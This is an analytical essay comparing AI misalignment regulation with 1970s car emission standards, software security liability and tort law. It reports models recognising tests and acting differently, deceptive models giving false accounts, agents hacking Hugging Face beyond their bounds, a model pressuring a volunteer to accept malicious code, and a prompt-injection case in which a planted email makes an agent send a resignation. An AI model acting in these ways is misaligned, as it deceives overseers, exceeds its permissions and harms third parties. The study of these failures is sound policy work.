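Federal laws of 1965 and 1967 had allowed only emission limits that existing technology could meet. The health secretary testified in 1967 that the state of the art had tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand" (quoted by Judge Leventhal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, 1973). In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90 percent from 1970 levels in their 1975 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides to follow in 1976. Congress based these limits on federal estimates of what public health required, rather than on what engineers thought possible.

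Starkman told Eagleton's hearing in March 1972 that "for the long run, I think we can do it, but for 1975, no." GM had tested 380 experimental cars and more than 600 catalysts, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Ford described a "kitchen sink" car that combined nearly every control it was testing. The car appeared to meet the 1975 limits when new, but every car in the durability tests missed them by a wide margin within 15,000 miles, and the law required cars to meet them for 50,000. Other engineers could check these results, so they were much better grounds for a claim of impossibility than the makers had offered in 1963.

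Five companies asked for the one-year delay the act allowed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused in May 1972. He had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had completed 50,000 miles. After adjusting the data for fuel, wear and other factors, he concluded that the companies had not shown the technology was unavailable.

In February 1973 the appeals court told the EPA administrator to reconsider his refusal to delay the emission limits. Judge Leventhal reasoned that wrongly granting a delay would do little damage to the air, but wrongly refusing one could do great damage to the economy, so the EPA needed a more reliable prediction to justify refusing. He also noted that strict limits could hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM failed and the government relaxed the limits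 for everyone, Ford would already have tooled up for cars that were cleaner but drove worse than its rivals'.

In April Ruckelshaus granted the delay but set interim limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works volume gives the figures, in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
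| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The interim limits were still about half the 1974 limits in most states. In California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold, they were strict enough to require catalytic converters, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce the converters before using them everywhere.

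All the makers had told the EPA that catalysts could not yet make the cuts the act required, but they disagreed about what was possible. GM and Ford thought they could put catalysts on the cars they sold in California in 1975, while Chrysler and some others feared that many would fail in customers' cars. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, planned to sell engines that met low limits without a catalyst. The ban on joint statements may have helped the EPA see these differences.

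Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, including many that did not need them to meet the interim limits. Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1977 and then 1978. In June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing standards until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). A memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library shows that his staff worried about fuel economy and sulphuric acid mist. In 1977 Congress set new deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The makers had therefore been right about the 1975 deadline, but within five years it had put a device on the road that had never been mass-produced before.

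### How a technology-forcing standard works

Under a technology-forcing standard like the 1970 act, the legislature bases the requirement on the result the public needs and sets a date after which companies may not sell products that fall short. Each company then has a reason to fund research that would otherwise bring no return, and outside suppliers can expect a market if they succeed. Regulators test the products and decide what to do if honest efforts fail. Such a standard needs a measurable target, a credible deadline, a way to grant delays, and at least an outline of a technical route.

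Companies can pass a poor test without fixing the problem it is meant to measure. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

A deadline stops working when nobody believes the penalty will be imposed. The EPA could in theory have shut down the car industry in 1975, but about one American job in seven depended on it, and Leventhal wrote that the agency would undoubtedly never do so. A government can also abandon its own standard. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts from the 1982 models. Most chose belts that owners could easily detach, and in 1981 the government dropped the rule because such belts might save few lives.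 The Supreme Court ruled in State Farm (1983) that the regulator should have considered requiring airbags alone, and wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

Allowing delays makes a strict deadline less dangerous, but companies have little reason to hurry if delays are too easy to get. The 1970 act therefore allowed a delay of only one year, required proof of good faith, and had the National Academy of Sciences study feasibility separately. Ruckelshaus also attached stricter interim limits to the delay so that carmakers could not stop work.

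A standard may fail if nobody yet has a technical way to meet it. In 1990 California required that 2 percent of the cars large manufacturers sold there be emission-free by 1998, which in practice meant electric cars. The state dropped the 1998 requirement in 1996 because batteries were not good enough.

### Which conditions hold for misalignment and deception

Some kinds of misalignment are measurable. A legislature could, for example, limit how often a model may try to deliver malicious code in a test like the UK AI Security Institute's. Setting a limit for misalignment in general would be much harder, because no single measurement covers everything a model might do that its developer did not intend.

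Even the narrower measurements are doubtful when models can detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen's cars also detected tests, and researchers caught them by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to count failures in real use. But a sensor measures exhaust directly, whereas a deceptive model may write a false account of what it did. Volkswagen's engineers had also deliberately written the software that recognised the test, so investigators could find it and hold people responsible, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

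Deadlines are in one way more credible for AI than they were for cars, because a government can block one new model while the developer keeps selling its older ones. In June 2026 the American government kept two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the industry carried on. But a ban on sales does not stop a developer from using a model internally, as OpenAI was doing with the research model behind most of the July hack.

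The National Academy of Sciences estimated that postponing the 1975 limits for a year would have only a small effect on total emissions, and Leventhal relied on this when he called mistakenly refusing the delay the greater risk. Nobody can similarly estimate the harm from a highly capable model that deceives its developer. If that harm could be very large, wrongly releasing a model is a greater risk than wrongly blocking it, because the public may suffer much more from the release than the developer would from losing some months of sales.

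The technical route is the weakest of the four conditions, though it is not entirely missing. OpenAI and Apollo's training cut o3's covert actions in tests by about 97 percent, a larger reduction than Congress demanded of car makers in 1970. But Ford's kitchen sink car also did well at first, and the models often detected that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

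Car engineers also understood their failures better. Starkman could tell senators that catalysts deteriorated because deposits covered them or they overheated, so engineers knew to make fuel cleaner and control the temperature. Researchers cannot explain as fully why a model still deceives after training. Requiring a large, measured reduction in one kind of misbehaviour therefore resembles the Clean Air Act, while requiring that models never deceive is closer to California requiring electric cars before the batteries were ready.

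## The software security comparison

Software makers have said for decades, correctly, that no complex program is free of flaws. Because this is true, it is a closer precedent for the AI companies' claim about misalignment than anything cigarette or car makers said. For a long time, the statement helped software makers avoid paying for the damage caused by flaws in their programs, including flaws they already knew about. Governments have since begun to expect more of software makers, without disputing that some flaws are inevitable.

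### Licences and repairs after sale

Customers usually have to accept a licence before installing a program. Under a typical licence, the maker supplies the program "as is" and owes the customer at most the purchase price if it fails. In 2000 Washington State's Supreme Court enforced such a licence against Mortenson, a construction company whose bid was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in a Timberline Software program. Timberline had already sent a corrected version to some customers who had run into the same bug, but Mortenson could recover no more than its licence fee.

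Software makers had reasonable arguments for these terms. A program runs on machines its maker has never seen, and a single flaw can affect every customer at once, so a maker that had to cover all the losses might charge far more or not sell at all. A maker can also copy a corrected program for almost nothing, while a car maker has to bring in each car for repair. Selling first and patching later could therefore suit both makers and customers. But these arguments are strongest for flaws that a careful maker would have missed, and the licences protected careless makers too.

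### What the hackers told the Senate

On 19 May 1998 the U.S. Senate Governmental Affairs Committee heard from Peter Neumann, a computer scientist, and from L0pht, a group of seven hackers who testified under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*, is best known for Mudge confirming that the group could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes.

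The witnesses agreed that perfect security was impossible. Senator John Glenn asked Neumann how he would make the Pentagon's computers absolutely secure, and Neumann replied, "You cannot." Space Rogue wanted makers to aim for systems that were very difficult to break into, rather than foolproof ones, and to plan for recovery when a break-in succeeded.

Senator Joseph Lieberman then asked whether the industry had answers but no financial reason to use them, or whether nobody had answers. Neumann said that several vendors already sold partial answers. Total security would remain impossible, he said, and the question was "what is the best you can do?"

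According to the hackers, makers were doing much less than their best. Mudge said that relatively trivial and inexpensive changes would secure several systems, including the one that carried messages to police cars. He also said that a first-year student could look at the code and spot a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into part of its memory than the space can hold. He thought makers left such flaws in because insecure software was cheaper and easier to sell and nobody held them liable. Many repaired a flaw only after L0pht had published it. Another member, Weld Pond, said that some makers gave a repair only to customers who complained, much as Timberline had done.

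Weld Pond also mentioned a company that sold bicycle locks for $30 to $40 and paid up to $1,000 if a thief stole the bicycle. Mudge added that the company knew its locks could be picked. It could still afford the guarantee, presumably because thieves seldom beat the lock. So a company can admit that its product will sometimes fail and still compensate customers when it does.

Senator Susan Collins asked whether liability would make software companies pay attention. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) wrote in its summary that both Neumann and L0pht blamed poor security on software makers' lack of liability. In the transcript, however, Neumann called liability "a real double-edged sword". He feared that people would refuse to acknowledge a problem if acknowledging it obliged them to act. He also thought liability would not work while practices were poor across the industry, because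 a careless company could point to what everyone else did.

### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft showed how much a software maker could improve security once it chose to. In 2001, self-spreading programs such as Code Red and Nimda attacked its software around the world. On 15 January 2002, its chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security".

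Many observers were sceptical. The Register, which printed the memo, objected that Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program, came only after years of public humiliation. Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC complained that Microsoft had patched individual programs instead of rethinking the architecture that left them open to attack (Swoyer, *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, 2002). *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust, and it set out ways to judge the company's progress.

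Microsoft did change how it worked. A slide published by USENIX, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. The company then developed its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps that teams follow while designing, writing and testing a product. The process began with Windows, and other teams at first criticised it as too Windows-centric, according to Microsoft (2022). From October 2003 Microsoft released most patches on a fixed day each month, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default. *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, a Silicon UK article from ten years after the memo, reports that security experts inside and outside the company said its software had become significantly harder to compromise.

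Software was still complex after those ten years, so complexity cannot have been the only reason for the earlier flaws. Another was that Microsoft had put features first. Anthropic made a comparable choice when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5. Microsoft's improvement depended on its own priorities, which could change again. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel investigating a Chinese break-in to American officials' email, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

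### From no flaws to no known classes of flaw

In March 2023 the Biden White House published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that proposed moving liability to software makers. The administration accepted that even the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every flaw, but it wanted Congress to stop makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to protect makers that followed secure practices from lawsuits. Congress did not pass such a law during Biden's term.

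The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, tried persuasion instead. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it started its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to shift the burden of security from users to technology companies. More than 250 companies signed a voluntary seven-part pledge to make progress on issues such as default passwords and patching. One part asked each company to work towards measurably reducing at least one class of flaw across its products.

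A class of flaw is a mistake that recurs in many programs for the same reason. SQL injection, for example, affects websites that use a database. Suppose a landlord's website has a box where tenants type their names. If the programmer inserts the typed text directly into a database command, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to read every tenant's records. The programmer could repair that one box, or could use parameterised queries throughout the site, which keep typed text separate from commands so that the database never treats it as one.

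David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recounts the history of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Researchers first described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of break-ins and leaks, programmers adopted better tools and default settings, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

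This experience changed what a customer or regulator could reasonably ask of a software maker. No maker can prove that its program has no flaws, but an inspector can check whether the program uses parameterised queries. If a maker's website still allows SQL injection, it is a poor excuse to say that every program has flaws, because this one has a known and complete remedy.

Other classes of flaw have lasted much longer. In June 2026 Jack Cable, who had helped lead CISA's campaign, told a House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was still finding buffer overflows, a kind of flaw discovered in 1972 (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Programmers can prevent most of them by using newer languages that manage memory safely. Cable also said that makers had fixed only 6 percent, or about 90, of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic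 had disclosed through Mythos. He concluded that the industry has to prevent whole classes of flaw rather than patch single bugs. Cable's company sells tools for doing this, but his argument is still a good one, because buffer overflows have lasted fifty years.

At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google said that cybersecurity "has never been an environment where absolute perfection is possible". Neumann had made the same point to senators 28 years earlier, but Joyce also described how Google builds security into its products. Members could then have asked which classes of flaw Google had eliminated.

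The campaign lost momentum. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek left the agency in April 2025, when about 300 firms had signed the pledge, and that their departure left the campaign's future uncertain. CISA could not penalise companies that signed and did nothing, so the pledge depended heavily on officials who kept asking about progress. By June 2026 Cable was making the campaign's case from outside the government, and wanted Congress to require federal contractors that write code with AI to prevent these flaws from the start.

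### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union put similar expectations into law with the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its stated aim is for products to reach the market "with fewer vulnerabilities". Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* reproduces the Act's central duties. Makers must secure a product to a level appropriate to its risks and, where applicable, sell it "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings.

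These main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then also provide security updates, usually for at least five years. A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty came first and has applied since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that a maker must report any flaw that attackers are already exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Reports go through a single online platform, which was running by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited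 vulnerabilities* (2026).

The act is slightly weaker than CISA's pledge, because it forbids known flaws rather than known classes of flaw. On its own, that rule would favour makers that never looked for flaws and so knew of none. The act partly addresses this problem by also requiring makers to assess risks and test their products regularly.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a repair becomes available. That deadline would suit an unsolved AI problem badly, because the report would never come due if nobody found a repair. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not anyone has found a remedy. Even if the reporting duty had already applied, the act would not have covered the research model behind most of the July 2026 hack, because it covers products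 on the market and OpenAI was only testing that model. The EU AI Act is a separate law with its own duties for developers.

### Prompt injection, an admitted open problem

Prompt injection is the security flaw that AI companies have most openly conceded may be permanent. An AI agent receives its instructions as text, and it also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the text from strangers, and the agent follows them. For example, a tenant might hide a line in a repair request telling the landlord's AI agent to refund a month's rent.

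A hidden order differs from misalignment as a cause of harm because it comes from a person, and the agent may be trying to do what it thinks the landlord wants. But both problems arise from how models learn, and neither has a reliable solution.

In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection that month as "a frontier, unsolved security problem". On 22 December OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called it an "open challenge" that, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had published research warning that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

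OpenAI also said it had trained an AI attacker to search for injections that worked on OpenAI's own agent. The attacker tests each injection in a simulator and revises it based on how the agent would reason and act. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the successful attacks and adjusts the safeguards around it. In one demonstration, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI published this example after updating the agent.

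The comparison with scams is partly fair, because people tolerate scams without expecting anyone to abolish them. But a scammer usually has to fool people one at a time, while an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy. OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests and give it narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but it gives users some of the responsibility that the 2023 strategy wanted makers to take.

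The British NCSC had reached a similar view of the science two weeks earlier, but gave blunter advice. David C argued that a database can keep commands apart from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like parameterised queries. He advised developers to limit what an agent can do, and passed on the rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have only that stranger's privileges. The landlord's agent could then record the tenant's request but not issue a refund. He wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

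OpenAI and the NCSC agreed that the problem might be permanent. The NCSC advised developers that some products should perhaps not use these models at all. OpenAI's post doesn't include that advice, and OpenAI went on improving a product it had already launched.

The problem remained open in 2026. On 1 May, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents with the phrase "careful adoption" in its title (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). In June, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

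Models have become better at resisting these attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figure for defense against instructions hidden in outside content. If 97.13 percent is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded, and an agent that met 100 independent attacks would have about a 95 percent chance of obeying at least one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

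By December, Mick McNeil, who runs the supplier Deliverance AI, was saying both that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" and that banks stay accountable when their agents fail, according to *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026). Regulators generally hold banks responsible for technology they buy. But a bank's responsibility to its customers does not settle what the supplier owes the bank, and software makers spent decades using licences to ensure that they owed their customers very little.

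Prompt injection will also be hard to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it counts as a "known exploitable vulnerability", a strict reading could keep every AI agent that reads outside text off the European market from December 2027. If it does not count because nobody can remove it, the rule will not cover one of the best-known flaws in these products. The duty to provide security appropriate to the risks allows a compromise, in which a maker could sell an agent that reads strangers' letters but not one that can also issue refunds without approval.

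### Where the comparison stops

| | SQL injection | Prompt injection | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the harm | An attacker | An attacker | The model |
| Can engineers locate the cause? | Yes, in particular lines of code | Only in general terms | Usually not |
| Is there a complete remedy? | Parameterised queries | None known | None known |
| How can an outsider check a repair? | Read the code and repeat the attack | Try many different attacks | Run many tests, which the model may recognise |

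A programmer who patches a flaw can usually explain why the old attack no longer works, while a developer who retrains a model can only observe that the bad behaviour is rarer in tests. Retraining may also have side effects, such as the laziness that worried Anthropic, and the fault may return in the next model.

AI developers do have one advantage over software vendors, whose patches many customers never install. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace or withdraw it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

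AI developers can also partly adopt the shift from fixing single flaws to preventing whole classes of them. Parameterised queries work even when the programmer is careless, and some safeguards work whatever a model has learned. For example, locking the landlord's visit log prevents the agent from making false entries, whether it is following a hidden order or pursuing a goal of its own, so the developer can remove that class of harm without finding the cause.

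These safeguards are software and have the usual flaws, like those that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in July 2026. Unlike other software makers, AI developers also cannot assume that their product will not search for weaknesses in the system around it. A misaligned model might, and their newest models are exceptionally good at finding such weaknesses.

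## What "nobody can solve it" does to legal liability

A software licence binds only the customer who accepted it. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the stranger can sue the developer under tort law, which covers compensation for harm where there is no contract. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and claimants can choose among several kinds of claim. A developer that says nobody can prevent deception makes some of these claims harder to win and others easier.

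### Negligence and the cost of precautions

People are negligent if they harm someone by failing to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

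Suppose a supplier's repair agent handles 20,000 requests in a winter. In one of every 1,000, it records a plumber's visit that never happened, and the tenant suffers $5,000 of damage. The expected loss is 20 × $5,000, or $100,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with a 1% chance of curing the agent before winter | $2 million | $1,000 | No |
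| Locking the visit log, which stops nine false visits in ten | $15,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Giving the work back to people, with the log already locked | $60,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Giving the work back to people, if nobody can lock the log | $60,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The lack of a solution therefore excuses the supplier for skipping the research, but not for leaving the log unlocked. If no safeguard worked, the supplier would have to keep the agent from doing the job under the formula.

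The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that courts deciding negligence cases look at how carefully people did something and rarely at whether they should have done it at all. A claimant is therefore better off naming a particular safeguard that the defendant should have used. In a suit over the Hugging Face hack, the obvious candidates would be monitoring the agents' reasoning and telling them to stay within bounds, both of which OpenAI already did elsewhere.

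The industry-wide claim also weakens a defence developers might otherwise have. Defendants are generally not liable in negligence for harm they could not have foreseen. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst worried that AI's errors would often be unforeseeable to the people using it. But a developer that has told Congress that all models misbehave in this way will struggle to claim it did not expect its own model to do so.

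The formula works badly for catastrophes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $100 million, which would justify very expensive precautions. But nobody can measure such a probability, so a court applying the formula would largely have to guess.

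### The tugs without radios

A developer may also argue that it was as careful as its competitors. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts that led other masters to take shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not ordinarily supply radios. Hand held them liable because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

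The ruling applies only to "available" devices. Radio sets were cheap and already on sale, so Hand did not have to decide what a tug owner owed before they were invented. A developer therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals also left their hacking tests unmonitored, since that only establishes industry custom. It can still argue that no working monitor existed, which is a claim about the state of the art.

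In 1998, Neumann feared that a careless software maker could defend itself by pointing to what everyone else did. Hand had rejected that as a complete defence in 1932, but juries may still consider custom as evidence, and it carries more weight in some fields. Courts usually judge doctors, for example, by what competent doctors customarily do. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi considers a similar standard for AI developers and concludes that it is too early for one. He favours strict liability for now, and thinks customary practice should become relevant later for questions on which experts still disagree.

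### Design defects and the missing alternative

A claimant can also argue that the product itself was defective. Many states follow a test that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

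An unsolved problem helps a developer most when a lawsuit depends on whether a safer design was available. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man fell from a motorboat, which circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that cuts the engine when the driver falls out. The Texas Supreme Court let the seller show that such switches were not available when it sold the boat, and upheld the jury's verdict for the seller. Someone harmed by a deceptive model is in a similar position to the family if the only alternative they can suggest is a model that never deceives, which nobody knows how to build.

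But the alternative design only has to reduce the risk. If tests showed that the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose not to release misbehaved much less than the released one, a claimant could cite it as an alternative design that Anthropic had already built. Anthropic could answer that this version was lazier and so not a reasonable substitute. A claimant could also argue that the product includes the software around the model, in which case the same model with a locked visit log would be an alternative design.

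Some states allow a design-defect claim without proof that a safer alternative design existed. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit against OpenAI in which a plaintiff from Hawaii used similar language. *Barker* also allows a claim where the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

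An older rule protects the makers of products that nobody can make safe. The Institute's 1965 summary of the law gave the rabies vaccine as an example. The vaccine could cause serious harm, but rabies was fatal, so a maker who prepared it properly and warned patients was not liable. An AI developer could try the same argument, but would have to show that the benefits justified the risk. A warning also does little for people who never used the product, such as the volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressured to accept malicious code.

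All of this assumes that an AI model counts as a product, which American courts have not settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app.

### Activities that care cannot make safe

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), another of the Institute's summaries, lists six factors for identifying them:

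1. The activity carries a high risk of some harm.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not common.
5. The place is unsuitable for it.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor decides the matter, but a developer that calls misalignment unsolved comes close to conceding the third.

Judge Richard Posner explained why that factor matters in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that if care can prevent an accident, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make people careful. If it cannot, strict liability gives them a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He refused to apply strict liability to the chemical's maker because careful handling of the tank car could have prevented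 the leak.

This makes it difficult for a developer to defend itself when sued on both grounds. To resist strict liability, it would want to show that precautions work. OpenAI, for example, could cite its figure of a hundredfold drop in attacks under its customer setup. The claimant would then ask in the negligence case why OpenAI had not used that setup in its hacking tests. A developer's best answer is that it took reasonable care, and that such care makes the risk small without removing it. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it took such care in July 2026.

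Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability. Under negligence law, a victim must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Strict liability removes that requirement and gives the developer a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of.

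Weil also addresses harms too large for any company to pay for. He proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases where the same fault could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a fault carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer can also expect it to cause ten smaller incidents, a court could add $100 million to the award in each. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before a catastrophe happened.

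The numbers are the weak point of this proposal, because a jury would have no sound way to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An extra $100 million for an incident that did $1 million of damage would be a hundred times the compensation. Congress or a state could change the liability rules, but not the constitutional limit.

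Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) objects more generally that when a machine does a person's job, courts should ask whether it acted as a reasonable person would have. If human clerks invented plumbers' visits more often than the repair agent did, strict liability for the agent's supplier could push landlords back to using clerks. This is a good argument about repair agents, but it is weaker for 700 agents attacking a company together, since no ordinary employee does anything similar.

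Judges may also be reluctant to extend a rule about explosives to software. Training frontier models is uncommon, but using AI is common, and section 520 requires courts to consider the activity's value. The rule covers only harm to people, land and physical property, so a company that lost only money or secrets in a break-in might not be covered.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows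 that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Being unable to repair a known defect does not qualify. A developer that has publicly described deception as a fault of all frontier models would therefore struggle to use the defence. The relevant knowledge also includes anything learned while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a developer that hosts and updates its own model keeps control for a long time.

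An English court decided a closely parallel case, *A v National Blood Authority*, in 2001, under similar wording in the EU's 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time they had no test to show which bags were affected. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in a 1995 case about reusable water bottles that sometimes exploded.

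A developer could try to distinguish these cases by arguing that it knew models sometimes deceive but could not have discovered the particular behaviour that did the damage, which may be unlike anything seen before. That argument is more persuasive for a new kind of attack than for a false entry in a visit log. The developer could also argue that its public warnings lowered the safety people were entitled to expect. That is difficult to argue because, according to the directive's introductory text, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

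Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data that they did not use professionally. A tenant whose furniture was ruined because no plumber came might succeed. Hugging Face could not have claimed, because it is a company and because the research model behind most of the attack was not on the market. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

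### Suits and investigations in the United States

The Hugging Face hack led to what appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law and seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI called the hack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit".

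LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault. In a negligence case, a company could probably still argue that no developer could have prevented the harm, because that is an argument about reasonable care.

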